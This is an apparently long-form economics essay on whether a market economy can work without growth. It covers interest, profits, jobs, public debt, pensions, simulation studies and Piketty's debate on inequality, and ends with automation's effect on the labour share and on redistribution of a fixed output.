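Some environmental writers reject MacAskill's framing of the problem. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects that the word "stagnation" makes every society without growth sound like a failure. It argues that a steady-state economy would still change in many ways, and that its members could use the time to reflect on what makes a good life. The review also argues that MacAskill underestimates ecological collapse, which it sees as the most serious threat to humanity and a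 consequence of growth.

A steady-state economy differs from a stagnant one in that it limits resource use, not knowledge. Its members could keep developing vaccines and clean energy, and could devote more of their research to safety. The risk model doesn't cover such a society because it treats technology as a single quantity that raises both danger and possible consumption.

The review's other proposal is to give up dangerous technologies, including human-level AI. It cites the technologist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 against developing the most dangerous technologies and pointed to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. If most future risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet, this approach could reduce risk more than either general growth or general stagnation. But rivals would have to agree to it and keep to the agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty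 against biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

The review ends with a thought experiment. In World A, 20 billion people live at once and destroy everything. In World B, only a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts another 300,000 years. The review ranks World B higher, and most people would probably agree. For World B to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, though, its total yearly risk would have to average no more than about 1 in 430,000, more than 400 times lower than the 0.1% in the first illustration. A small population and modest consumption would not reduce the risk that far while nuclear weapons and engineered viruses remained.

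## Can a market economy work at zero growth?

A rich society that stopped growing would probably still have banks, private firms, wages and pensions. Many people believe these cannot work without growth in total output. They usually point to interest on debt, jobs, public debt, and the cost of pensions and health care.

Growth may be necessary to an economy or merely convenient. *Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) distinguishes the two by how far firms, households and states are coerced into pursuing growth and how far they freely choose it. Growth is necessary for a government that would default without it, but merely convenient if the government would only have to raise taxes.

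### Interest

The writer Richard Douthwaite argued that the economy must grow continuously or collapse, because almost all money begins as interest-bearing debt. If a bank creates 100 by lending it to a firm at 5% interest, the firm owes 105 but only 100 exists, so it seems that someone must borrow more each year to supply the missing 5.

But there is enough money to pay the interest, because money circulates. When the firm pays 5 in interest, the bank pays it out to its staff, depositors and shareholders. They spend it on the firm's goods, and next year the firm can pay its interest with the same 5. Interest moves income from borrowers to lenders, which can happen every year in an economy of constant size.

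The argument is stronger if some of the money doesn't return to borrowers. In 2009 the economist Mathias Binswanger pointed out that banks keep part of their profits as a buffer against bad loans, and he concluded that zero growth is not feasible in the long run. Fontana and Sawyer (2023), in *The macroeconomics of near zero growth of GDP*, answer that banks need a bigger buffer only if they lend more in total. If new loans merely replace repaid ones, banks can pay out all their profits.

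In *Credit creation and the 'growth imperative'*, Jackson and Victor (2015) tested the claim in a model of an economy roughly like Canada's or Britain's. The model is "stock-flow consistent", meaning that every payment has a payer and a receiver and every debt is someone else's asset, so all money is accounted for. With loans at 5% interest and banks required to hold safe assets worth 8% of their loans, output stayed flat throughout the simulation, as it did at every other loan rate they tried between 0 and 15%. The model economy could also slow from 2% growth to zero without collapsing.

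One working example is enough to refute the claim that interest always forces growth, but Jackson and Victor chose starting values at which no sector saves on balance. If households as a group kept saving, firms or the government would have to go ever deeper into debt. Households' net saving can be zero even while workers save for retirement, if pensioners spend what they saved. But *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* argues that people's saving habits keep interest rates too high for full employment, which gives governments a political reason to pursue growth.

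The model economy was also fragile. After a brief 5% fall in consumer spending, it recovered if firms closed 10% of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year. If they closed 15%, which Jackson and Victor put at the top of the typical range for rich countries, the swings grew until the economy broke down. It also collapsed when the government cut spending to keep its budget balanced, but stabilized when the government spent more in slumps and less in booms. So this economy needs an active government, although a growing economy might need one just as much.

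### Profit

Firms need profits as well, and many people assume that profits need growth. Cordonnier and Mazier (2024), in *Long-term sustainability of zero-growth capitalism*, work out when they do. In an economy without a government or foreign trade, total profit after replacing worn-out machines is

net investment + owners' spending − workers' saving.

Net investment is what firms add to their capital beyond replacement, and at zero growth it is zero. If owners then spend 20 of their dividends and workers save 5 of their wages, profits are 20 minus 5, or 15, every year.

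Owners as a group can therefore live on their profits in a flat economy, but they cannot keep reinvesting them. Fontana and Sawyer make the same point with an older formula, in which capital grows at the rate of profit times the share of profits that owners save. If owners save 40% of their profits, growth of 2% implies a profit rate of 5%. If they still saved 40% at zero growth, the profit rate would be zero. To keep it above zero, owners would have to save less or the government would have to borrow what they save. Fontana and Sawyer expect profit rates well below today's. Cordonnier and Mazier suggest that returns on shares would keep falling until households no longer saved on balance.

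A single firm could still grow by taking customers from others, and it may have little choice about investing. Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation*, do not regard competition or the hope of profit as growth imperatives. The later working paper *The contested concept of growth imperatives* does identify a compulsion to invest, and traces it to new technology. If one bakery buys an oven that halves its labour costs, the others have to buy one too or close. But the bakeries could still bake the same total amount of bread with fewer workers, and those laid off would need other jobs.

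### Jobs

If output per hour rises by 1.5% a year while total output stays flat, the hours of work needed to produce it fall by 26% over 20 years (1 − 1/1.015^20). If everyone shares the reduction, a 40-hour week becomes a 30-hour week. Weekly pay need not fall, because hourly pay can rise by 35% without changing the labour share.

If the working week stays at 40 hours, some people will have no work. In a workforce of 100 with 5 unemployed today, nearly 30 would be unemployed after 20 years. Firms would probably make many of these cuts by not hiring, so young people would bear a large part of the loss. High unemployment would also make it harder for those who kept their jobs to bargain over pay.

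Cordonnier and Mazier's equations show how this can get worse. Suppose output is 100. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it, owners receive 40 and spend half, and firms spend 20 on replacing machines. Then output per worker rises by 10%, working hours don't change, and unions only manage to keep pay per worker constant. Workers now earn less per unit of output, so they can buy a smaller share of what firms could sell. With these invented numbers, output falls by 12% and employment by 20%, while total profits stay at 40.

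A typical worker in a rich country worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and works between about 1,350 and 1,800 today, a fall of roughly 0.5% a year. A zero-growth economy with productivity growth of 1.5% a year would have to cut hours three times as fast. Fontana and Sawyer stress that no market mechanism would do this automatically. Unions and governments would have to set shorter hours, and they might have to stop people from working longer to earn more.

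Cordonnier and Mazier conclude that a growing workforce would make full employment harder to maintain than rising productivity would. When productivity rises, hours have to fall, but hourly pay can rise enough to make up for it. When the workforce grows, more workers have to share the same total income. If the workforce grew by 0.5% a year for 20 years, hours per worker would have to fall by 33% and weekly pay by about 9%. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, hours would have to fall by only 18%, and weekly pay could rise by about 11%. Low birth rates would therefore make it easier to share work in an economy that isn't growing.

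The problem would also shrink if productivity rose more slowly. *On the conceptualizability of a post growth economy* points out that influential mainstream theories allow stable zero growth, for example if new technology saves resources rather than labour. Working hours would then not have to fall, but hourly pay couldn't rise much.

Full employment requires growth only if people cannot agree to work less. That agreement is hard to reach, which helps explain why governments treat growth as necessary.

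Spending would have to change as well. If capital is worth three years' output, an economy that grows by 2% a year puts 6% of its output into net investment. At zero growth people could consume that 6%, but if they don't spend it, firms can't sell everything they can produce. Fontana and Sawyer think the government may then need to run a deficit to maintain full employment.

### Public debt

Deficits are harder to sustain without growth. Let D be the public debt, Y yearly output and g its growth rate, and let r be the rate of return that the government's lenders earn. Interest adds rD to the debt each year. The government can offset this with a primary surplus, which is the amount by which its revenue exceeds its spending before interest. If debt is to stay constant relative to output, it can grow only as fast as output does, by gD. The primary surplus therefore has to be rD − gD, or as a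 share of output

(r − g) × D/Y.

Both rates must include inflation or both must exclude it. Pearson's *The fiscal arithmetic of sustainable public debt* calls this the "r − g" rule. The table applies it to a country whose debt equals a year's output. A minus sign means the government can run a primary deficit.

| Primary surplus needed, as a share of output | Interest rate of 1% | Interest rate of 2% | Interest rate of 4% |
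|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 2% a year | −1% | 0% | 2% |
| Output grows by 1% a year | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Output stays flat | 1% | 2% | 4% |

At an interest rate of 2%, a country that went from 2% growth to zero would have to permanently raise taxes or cut spending by 2% of output. That is painful but possible, since Italy and Belgium ran larger primary surpluses in the late 1990s. If the government only balanced its budget before interest, its debt would double in 35 years.

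Inflation can limit the debt ratio even if real output is flat. Fontana and Sawyer note that if the total deficit, including interest, stays at a constant share of output, the debt ratio settles at that share divided by the growth rate of output in current prices. With a deficit of 3% of output, real growth of 2% and inflation of 2%, debt settles at 75% of output. With the same inflation but no real growth, it settles at 150%, and with neither growth nor inflation, it rises indefinitely. But lenders usually demand higher interest when they expect inflation, so interest payments may take up a growing share of the deficit.

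The surplus a government needs depends as much on interest rates as on growth. If rates fell as far as growth did, the government would not need a larger surplus. Japan's output has grown slowly since the early 1990s, yet in the 2010s its government owed more than twice the country's yearly output at interest rates of around 1% or less. A heavily indebted country that lenders trust less could not count on such low rates.

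Jackson and Jackson (2025) warn in *Public debt and the post-growth challenge* that rich countries without growth could face a choice between austerity and spiralling debt. They add that ageing populations, climate change and international tensions will make debt difficult to stabilise at any growth rate. They recommend more flexible monetary and fiscal policy. For example, a central bank can hold interest rates down, but it risks higher inflation if it does so for long.

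### Pensions and care

In a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Suppose one generation earns total wages of 100 and pays 20% into the scheme. Thirty years later these workers have retired, and the next generation pays in 20% of its wages. If total wages have grown by 1.5% a year, they are now 156, so the pensioners receive 31 for the 20 they paid. Their contributions have earned 1.5% a year, the growth rate of total wages. If total wages stay flat, the pensioners get back 20 and earn nothing, and if total wages fall by 0.5% a year, they get back 17.

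A pay-as-you-go pension scheme can survive a return of zero because it pays out only what comes in. Ageing puts it under more strain. If workers contribute 20% of their wages, the average pension is 60% of the average wage when there are three workers for each pensioner, and 40% when there are two.

Growth doesn't change those percentages, but it makes them easier to accept. If wages rise by 1.5% a year for 30 years, a pension worth 40% of the new wage buys slightly more than a pension worth 60% of the old one did. If wages stay flat, the fall from 60% to 40% takes away a third of pensioners' income, unless workers pay in 30% of their wages or retire later. Growth therefore lets governments reduce pensions relative to wages without making any pensioner poorer.

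Pension schemes that invest their members' contributions depend on growth in a different way. Suppose a share pays a yearly dividend of 4 and investors want a return of 6%. The share is worth 100 if they expect the dividend to grow by 2% a year, but only 67 if they expect it to stay flat. News that growth was over could therefore cut the value of a pension fund's shares by a third at once.

Health and social care would become harder to pay for in a flat economy even if the population were not ageing, because they need so many hours of work. If total working hours fall by 26% over two decades but care needs as many hours as before, a care sector that uses 15% of working hours today would use 20% by the end of that period.

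*Making healthcare and pensions growth-resilient* (Corlet Walker and Leoni, 2026) examines both systems in Britain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands. It rates Finnish and Dutch pensions as the best prepared for an end to growth. Italy's pensions face financial problems, and Britain's are especially unequal. No country's health system was clearly more resilient than the others. Health costs are already outpacing budgets in all four countries, even though their economies still grow, and staff and patients bear much of the burden through low pay, understaffing and unmet needs.

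They also simulated five ways Britain could move to an economy without growth. Without reforms, spending on pensions and health rose sharply as a share of a shrinking GDP, and public debt became unsustainable even with much higher taxes. A package of reforms, including less unnecessary treatment and a different rule for raising pensions each year, kept debt under control and still improved health care. Because output shrinks in these simulations, they are a harsher test than flat output would be.

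Some of the pressure to grow comes from how countries organise care. *Building an Economy That Works*, from the research centre CUSP at the University of Surrey, summarises several studies of this. One attributes social care's dependence on growth partly to rent seeking, which means trying to capture existing income rather than create more. Another, based on company accounts and interviews with British care workers, found that investment firms had cut staffing in care homes to raise profits. Governments could remove this kind of dependence by regulating owners more strictly.

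### Simulating a century without growth

An economy could pass each of these tests and still be unstable. *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (Barrett, 2017) examines how much growth affects stability by comparing growing and non-growing economies in the same model. The model is based on the ideas of the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that firms borrow too much in good times and so cause the next crisis. Productivity grew by either 2% a year or not at all. Both economies could be stable or unstable, depending on how quickly firms changed their debts. Large drops in employment were more frequent at zero growth, but workers received a larger share of income.

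In the model, firms use their profits to invest or pay off debt. At zero growth they need no net investment, so profits fall and the labour share is higher. If firms' debts equal a year's output, Barrett's equations give a labour share of 70% at 2% growth and 74% at zero growth.

Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, went further and simulated individual households, firms and banks. Each quarter, firms hire workers, set prices and apply for loans, households shop for the cheapest goods they can find, and firms that run out of money go bankrupt. Terry-Doyle and Barrett left out government to see how unstable the private economy is by itself. They combined productivity growth of 2% or zero with a weaker or stronger appetite for debt among firms, ran each of the four combinations 100 times, and analysed a century of each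 run.

In normal times, the zero-growth economy had steadier output, lower and steadier unemployment, and a higher labour share than the growing one, and a chain of defaults would have destroyed less wealth. But a few large, old firms dominated markets more, and inflation was higher. When the labour share is constant, inflation equals wage growth minus productivity growth. If wages rise by 3% a year, prices rise by 1% when productivity grows by 2%, and by 3% when it doesn't grow.

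Terry-Doyle and Barrett define a crisis as a period when output shrinks by more than 3%. Crises were more frequent and more severe without growth, and more firms went bankrupt in them. Severity in the table is the loss of output beyond the 3% threshold.

| | Chance of a crisis in a given year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, weaker appetite for debt | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| 2% growth, stronger appetite for debt | 0.46% | 1.08% |
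| Zero growth, weaker appetite for debt | 0.74% | 2.75% |
| Zero growth, stronger appetite for debt | 0.66% | 2.44% |

Even the highest of these rates is less than one crisis a century. The definition also exaggerates the difference, because an economy that normally grows by 2% needs a bigger shock to reach −3% than one that normally stays flat. Terry-Doyle and Barrett rejected the usual definition of a recession for this reason, but their own threshold has a milder form of the same bias.

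The encouraging result on unemployment is no more reliable. Output stays flat in the model because productivity stays flat, so better technology doesn't reduce the need for workers. The simulation therefore can't show whether a flat economy could keep everyone employed if output per hour kept rising.

Growing economies have crises too, and the pursuit of growth can contribute to them. Jackson (2018) argues in *The Post-Growth Challenge* that governments tried to sustain growth after the 1970s oil shocks with cheap credit and looser financial rules. Households and firms built up debts as a result, which made the financial system more fragile before the 2008 crash.

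Terry-Doyle and Barrett's simulation leaves out foreign trade and investment, but they warn that low profits could drive capital out of a country that stopped growing while others did not. Rich countries could avoid some of this by stopping together, but that could harm the poorer countries that sell to them and borrow from them. CUSP reports that in simulations by Dario Leoni, Andrew Jackson and Tim Jackson, an unregulated end to growth in rich countries could cause debt crises, inflation and unemployment in poor ones. In the simulations, avoiding these problems required international cooperation and financial transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

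## Does inequality rise when growth stops?

In the simulations by Terry-Doyle and Barrett, workers received a larger share of income when growth stopped. The French economist Thomas Piketty expects the opposite. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), his history of wealth since the eighteenth century, he argues that slow growth lets capital accumulate relative to income, so its owners receive a growing share of income. If Piketty is right, a society without growth would have to redistribute a lot just to keep inequality at today's level.

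### Piketty's two laws

The first of Piketty's "fundamental laws of capitalism" is true by definition. The capital share is

r × K/Y,

where r is the rate of return on capital, K is the value of all capital and Y is a year's national income. If capital is worth six years' income and earns 5% a year, its owners receive 30% of national income.

The second law gives the level that K/Y reaches in the long run. If people save a share s of national income, they add s × Y to capital each year. For capital to grow as fast as total income, at the rate g, they have to add g × K. The ratio stops changing when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

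K/Y = s/g.

If people save 12% of income, capital settles at 4 times annual income when total income grows by 3% a year, and at 12 times when it grows by 1%. At zero growth, capital keeps rising relative to income, because people keep adding to it while income stays the same. Slower population growth raises the ratio of capital to income just as slower technical progress does, since both reduce the growth of total income.

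Together, the two laws give a long-run capital share of r × s/g. If r stayed at 5%, the share would be 20% at 3% growth, 60% at 1% and 100% at 0.6%. The share can't go any higher, so r has to fall at some point. Piketty expects r to fall by less than K/Y rises.

### How much would people save?

Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, object to the assumption about saving. Piketty's s is net saving, which is what people save beyond the cost of replacing worn-out capital. Growth textbooks use gross saving, which includes that cost, and divide it by gross output. The long-run ratio of capital to gross output is then

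s / (g + δ),

where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With gross saving of 24% and δ at 5%, the ratio is 3 at 3% growth, 4 at 1% and only 4.8 at zero.

These ratios can't be compared directly with Piketty's, because they use gross output, which is larger than the net income he uses. The table therefore converts them with Krusell and Smith's formulas. It also shows what each assumption about gross or net saving implies for the other.

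| Growth of total output | Capital ÷ net income, if net saving stays at 12% | Gross saving this requires | Capital ÷ gross output, if gross saving stays at 24% | The same capital ÷ net income | Net saving this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 | 27% | 3 | 3.5 | 11% |
| 1% | 12 | 45% | 4 | 5 | 5% |
| 0% | no limit | 100% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0% |

Both formulas are correct, so the dispute is about how people behave when growth slows. In Piketty's version, people keep adding to capital even when income is flat. Replacement costs rise with the capital stock, and once capital approaches 20 times gross output, replacing 5% of it each year takes nearly everything the economy produces, leaving almost nothing to consume. In the textbook version, people save a constant share of gross output, and at zero growth all of that saving eventually goes to replacing worn-out capital.

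One would also expect zero net saving from a household whose wage never changes. It can spend its wage and all its investment income every year, and its wealth stays the same.

Krusell and Smith are clearly right about zero growth. At 1% growth, Piketty's assumption requires gross saving of 45%, which China has reached but no large Western country has. Their evidence from actual saving is weaker. In the United States since 1950, net saving was lower in decades of slower growth, but that is only six data points from one country. They acknowledge that figures for a small group of rich countries between 1970 and 2010 show no clear pattern.

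They call the rise in the capital-to-income ratio "modest", yet on Piketty's measure it goes from 3.5 to 6.3. If the return on capital, r, stayed at 5%, capital's share of income would rise from 18% to 32%. How much that share rises therefore depends heavily on how far r falls.

### How easily can capital replace labour?

More capital lowers the return on capital, because a worker with two hammers gains little from a third. How much the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. In the production function that both sides of this debate use, the capital share is proportional to

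(K/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ).

The table shows what happens if K/Y doubles and the capital share was 30% to begin with.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Return on capital | New capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 75% | 15% |
| 1 | falls by 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 | falls by 37% | 38% |
| 2 | falls by 29% | 42% |

If σ is below 1, workers gain from the extra capital at the owners' expense. Piketty thinks σ is between 1.3 and 1.6 because those values fit the rise in capital shares in recent decades.

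Most direct estimates are lower. *The Piketty Transition* (Carroll and Young, 2015) cites a survey of 31 studies, only five of which found a value above 1. A later review of 2,419 estimates reached a similar conclusion for the United States, according to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The economist Matthew Rognlie has shown that the elasticity is always smaller for net income, which Piketty's laws use, than for gross output.

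Piketty's main historical evidence is that in the mid-twentieth century Britain and France had both less capital relative to output and a lower capital share than before or since. With σ below 1, less capital should have meant a higher capital share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually strictly at the time. They add that, according to Rognlie, the capital-output ratio and the capital share move in opposite directions after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices. The episode is therefore weak evidence for a high σ.

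### A century of slowing growth

Jackson and Victor (2016), in *Does slow growth lead to rising inequality?*, tested Piketty's claim in a model that, like their model of interest and debt, accounts for every payment. The details here come from the 2015 working paper. In the model, growth of total income falls steadily from 2% to zero over 100 years, while people keep saving 8% of national income. The assumption about saving is Piketty's own, so the test favours his claim.

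Capital more than doubles relative to income. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls by more than half, and if σ is 1, it stays at 33%. If σ is 5, it rises to almost 70%, but an elasticity of 5 is far above most estimates. At Piketty's values of 1.3 to 1.6, a doubling of the capital–income ratio would raise a share of 33% substantially, but only to about 39–43%.

The capital share alone doesn't show how unequal incomes are, so Jackson and Victor also simulated a society in which 20% of people, the "capitalists", own 80% of the wealth. Everyone earns the same wage, and workers save less than capitalists. Capitalists' incomes start 166% higher than workers'. After a century of slowing growth, they are almost 450% higher if σ is 5, but less than 50% higher if σ is 0.5.

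Growth by itself does not keep incomes equal. Two groups started out equal, and growth stayed at a constant 2%, but one group saved more. By the end of the century, its incomes were up to 50% higher than the other group's.

The simulations leave out two dangers. They assume that owners earn only what their capital adds to production, whereas powerful owners could demand more. They also compare the average incomes of two groups, which hides differences among workers. If output per hour kept rising by 1.8% a year, unemployment in the model would exceed 70% by the end of the century, and average pay would be a poor guide to how most workers lived.

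### r and g

Piketty's second argument concerns individual fortunes. The larger the gap between the rate of return (r) and the growth rate (g), the more easily old fortunes stay on top. If a family's fortune earns 5% a year and the economy grows by 3%, the family has to reinvest three-fifths of the return to keep up with the economy. If the economy grows by 1%, one-fifth is enough. At zero growth, the family can spend the whole return forever without falling behind.

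Whether the gap widens when growth stops depends again on r. In the standard theory of saving, the long-run return is roughly

r = ρ + γg,

where g is the growth rate of output per person. The rate ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, and γ, as in the model of existential risk, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be much richer in future have little reason to save, so they do so only for a high return. When growth stops, they accept a lower one. They build up capital until its return has fallen to ρ.

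The gap r − g is therefore ρ + (γ − 1)g. When growth slows, the gap shrinks if γ is above 1, stays the same if γ is 1, and widens if γ is below 1. Krusell and Smith report that most researchers use a value of 1 or slightly more.

Historical evidence partly supports Piketty on this point. He estimates that capital earned around 4–5% a year in the centuries before 1800, when growth was close to zero, so r does not always fall to a low level when g does. But owners in those centuries risked losing their wealth to war, fire or a king's demands, and some of that return compensated them for that risk.

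### The Piketty transition

Carroll and Young built this theory of r into a model of an economy whose growth falls from 2% to zero. Each household in the model is permanently either a capitalist or a worker. Capitalists own all the productive capital, while workers can save only in assets such as cash, which lose value through inflation. Both groups are equally patient, so capitalists are rich because of what they are allowed to own.

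In the simplest version, ρ is about 1% and γ is 2. When growth stops, the return on capital falls from 5.1% to 1.0%, and r − g falls from about 3% to 1%. Capitalists own much more capital, but each unit earns far less, and the extra capital raises wages. Unless σ is high, the ratio of a capitalist's income to a worker's is lower than it was with growth.

Depreciation explains much of this result. Capital in the model loses 2.5% of its value each year. At a return of 5.1%, about two-thirds of what capital earns before depreciation is income for its owners, and the rest replaces worn-out machines. At a return of 1.0%, less than a third is income. Owners could therefore receive a larger share of gross output and still have less to spend.

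Inequality is higher at zero growth only if the elasticity σ is well above 1. Carroll and Young find that the explosive rise Piketty describes requires a σ of 1.33 if the capital share is 0.36, which is higher than nearly every estimate in the survey they cite. At a σ of about 1.44, the highest value the model allows, owners would receive 99% of gross output. Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6 includes both values, so anyone who accepts it has good reason to worry. Carroll and Young also state, in a summary halfway through their paper, that zero growth always raises inequality, but this contradicts their abstract and most of their results.

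Carroll and Young then added unpredictable changes in what each person can earn. In this version, the Gini coefficient for wealth falls only from 0.84 to 0.83 over more than a century, with no large rise in inequality along the way. They also tried to keep r high, first by removing the risk on individual capitalists' investments and then by making capital more important in production. Neither change produced the outcome Piketty predicts.

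A Gini coefficient of 0.83 is still extreme. The model gives no reason to expect that the end of growth would concentrate wealth much further or spread it more evenly.

### Do the most patient people end up owning everything?

Small differences in patience can lead to large differences in wealth over a long time. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that a society would eventually divide into thrifty people who have everything they want and improvident people at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980, showing that the most patient households own all the capital in a simple long-run equilibrium.

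Suppose one family will hold on to its wealth for a return of 2% a year and another needs 3%. While capital earns 4%, both save. Their saving lowers the return, and once it falls below 3%, the second family starts to spend its wealth. The first family keeps saving until the return reaches 2%. By then the second family has no wealth left and lives on its wages. If it could borrow against its future wages, it would eventually owe those to its lenders as well.

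This takes generations. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of consumption, the ratio of the impatient family's consumption to the patient family's falls by only 1% a year, so it halves in about 70 years. Growth doesn't prevent this result. It raises the return that every family requires, but by the same amount if γ is the same for all of them, so the most patient family still requires the lowest return.

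Real families differ from those in Becker's model in ways that weaken the result. People who might lose their jobs keep some savings even if they are impatient, and workers save for retirement. Patience also changes from one generation to the next, so an heir may spend what a thrifty parent saved.

Krusell and Smith simulated an economy with unemployment, in which households' patience changes at random. The return households require varies from about 2.9% to 5.2% a year, a wider spread than in the example above. Yet the richest 1% own 21% of the wealth and the richest tenth own about two-thirds, rather than all of it.

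When Krusell and Smith reduced growth in this economy from about 2.8% a year to zero, the share of the richest 1% barely changed. This matters more than the fall in the Gini coefficient for wealth, from 0.795 to 0.767, which happened because poor households saved more. They saved more because unemployment benefits in the model don't rise with other incomes, so losing a job is more costly in a richer society. Krusell and Smith expect that the Gini coefficient would not fall if benefits kept pace.

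Even in Becker's model, people without capital earn wages. If the capital share is a third, the impatient majority still earns two-thirds of all income, but only as long as production requires their work.

### What if machines replace labour?

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, capital was of little use without workers, so owners who accumulated more of it drove down their own returns and raised wages. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, an extra robot no longer needs an extra worker to be useful, so that correction stops and the capital share rises towards 100%. Wages could still be high in absolute terms, but they would be a tiny part of total income.

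Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They think automation could push the income figure to around 0.95, because much of what ordinary families own would gain little from it. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, while the richest tenth own 93% of the shares that households hold in public companies. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

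Differences in saving would then widen the gap further. If capital earns 10% a year, a family that reinvests everything will be about ten times as rich after 50 years as a family that started with the same wealth but reinvested only half its returns. This is a faster version of the Ramsey–Becker result, and the poorer family would have no significant wages to live on or rebuild from. Rich investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

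The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. He argues that the labour share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows without limit. Such growth requires the return on capital to stay above depreciation plus the return savers require. AI chips may lose 30% of their value each year because better ones keep replacing them. If savers want a further 3%, each new chip has to earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many chips there already are. If the return ever falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

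Albrecht's second condition is hard to meet, but the first isn't enough by itself. If a robot can do exactly what a worker does, the worker can still earn what the robot would cost. The labour share then approaches zero only as robots multiply or become very cheap. Albrecht's reply offers limited comfort, because workers would get 20% of income if the capital share were 80%, compared with 60% if it were 40%, and most families own too little capital to make up the difference. He adds that as long as wages still matter, a tax on capital could reduce them, because people would build less capital.

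Another objection is that people may want other people to do certain things for them. Patel discusses this in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* with Trammell and Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. They offered much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect what they offered for the AI print. If people feel this way about doctors and teachers too, automation could make everything else so cheap that most spending goes to human work. The labour share could then stay high or even rise.

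Trammell accepts that this is possible but thinks it less likely. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago predicting that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Some rich people also never seem to have enough. If they save the most, they will own most of the wealth, and the capital share will depend on what they buy. In the past, such fortunes shrank when heirs wasted them or foundations gave them away.

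Experience so far does not settle the argument, because no important product is fully automated. Trammell notes that even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half the income across the whole supply chain.

### The American labour share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the decline from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. That share is on track to be below half this year for the first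 time since 1929.

The American economy was growing fast when the share reached its low, so the fall is not evidence that slow growth favours capital. It also isn't clear evidence of automation by AI, because most of the decline came earlier. GDN Online attributes the long trend to weaker unions and to companies moving factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

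The labour share is also hard to measure. BLS put it at 52.9% for the second quarter in its productivity figures, according to GDN Online, but at 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It must have revised the figure upwards since then, because it now calls 53.0% the record low. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentions research finding that the labour share hasn't fallen at all if one applies the same accounting rules to every year. Both American measures also count the cost of replacing capital as part of capital's share, so the measured labour share can fall as companies buy more software and chips, which lose value quickly, even if owners keep no more income.

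### If growth stops after automation

Trammell and Patel mostly describe an economy still growing fast. If machines did all the work and growth then stopped at physical limits, another robot would add little output, because there would be no spare land or energy for it to use. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world. People can't lower the return on land by making more of it, as they can with machines. Income would then go to whoever owned the land and energy, and wages would not rise to offset this.

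## How much redistribution would a fixed output require?

A society may want to reduce inequality whether or not inequality rises when growth stops. In a hypothetical country with a constant population and an annual output of 100, the poorer half of the people get 20, the richest tenth get 40, and everyone in between gets the other 40. The government wants to raise the poorer half's income by 50%, which costs 10 a year.

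If output grows by 2% a year, it rises from 100 to 110 in about five years, and the government can give the whole increase to the poorer half without reducing anyone else's income. If output doesn't grow, giving the poorer half the same 10 means taking it from the richer half. The richest tenth would lose a quarter of their income if they paid alone. If the whole richer half paid in proportion to income, each of them would lose an eighth.

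| Income | Today | After five years of 2% growth | Without growth, if the richest tenth pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| People in between | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Richest tenth | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 100 |

Growth does not redistribute income by itself. If everyone's income grew by 2% a year, the poorer half would have 50% more after about 20 years but would still get only a fifth of the total. Growth does allow a government to redistribute without leaving anyone with less than before. With total income still growing by 2% a year, the poorer half could gain the same 50% in ten years if their income grew by 4.1% a year and everyone else's by 1.4%.

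The richest tenth give something up even in the growing country, because with equal growth they would have had 44 after five years instead of 40. But they never had that extra 4, whereas under a fixed output they would lose 10 that they were used to.

### Dividing the world's output

The International Monetary Fund estimates world output per person at about $25,600 in 2026, measured at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which corrects for price differences between countries. The world average is close to Brazil's $24,600. Output per person is $95,200 in the United States, $68,500 in Britain and $5,000 in Ethiopia. If every country produced the world average, output per person would fall by 73% in the United States and 63% in Britain, and would rise fivefold in Ethiopia.

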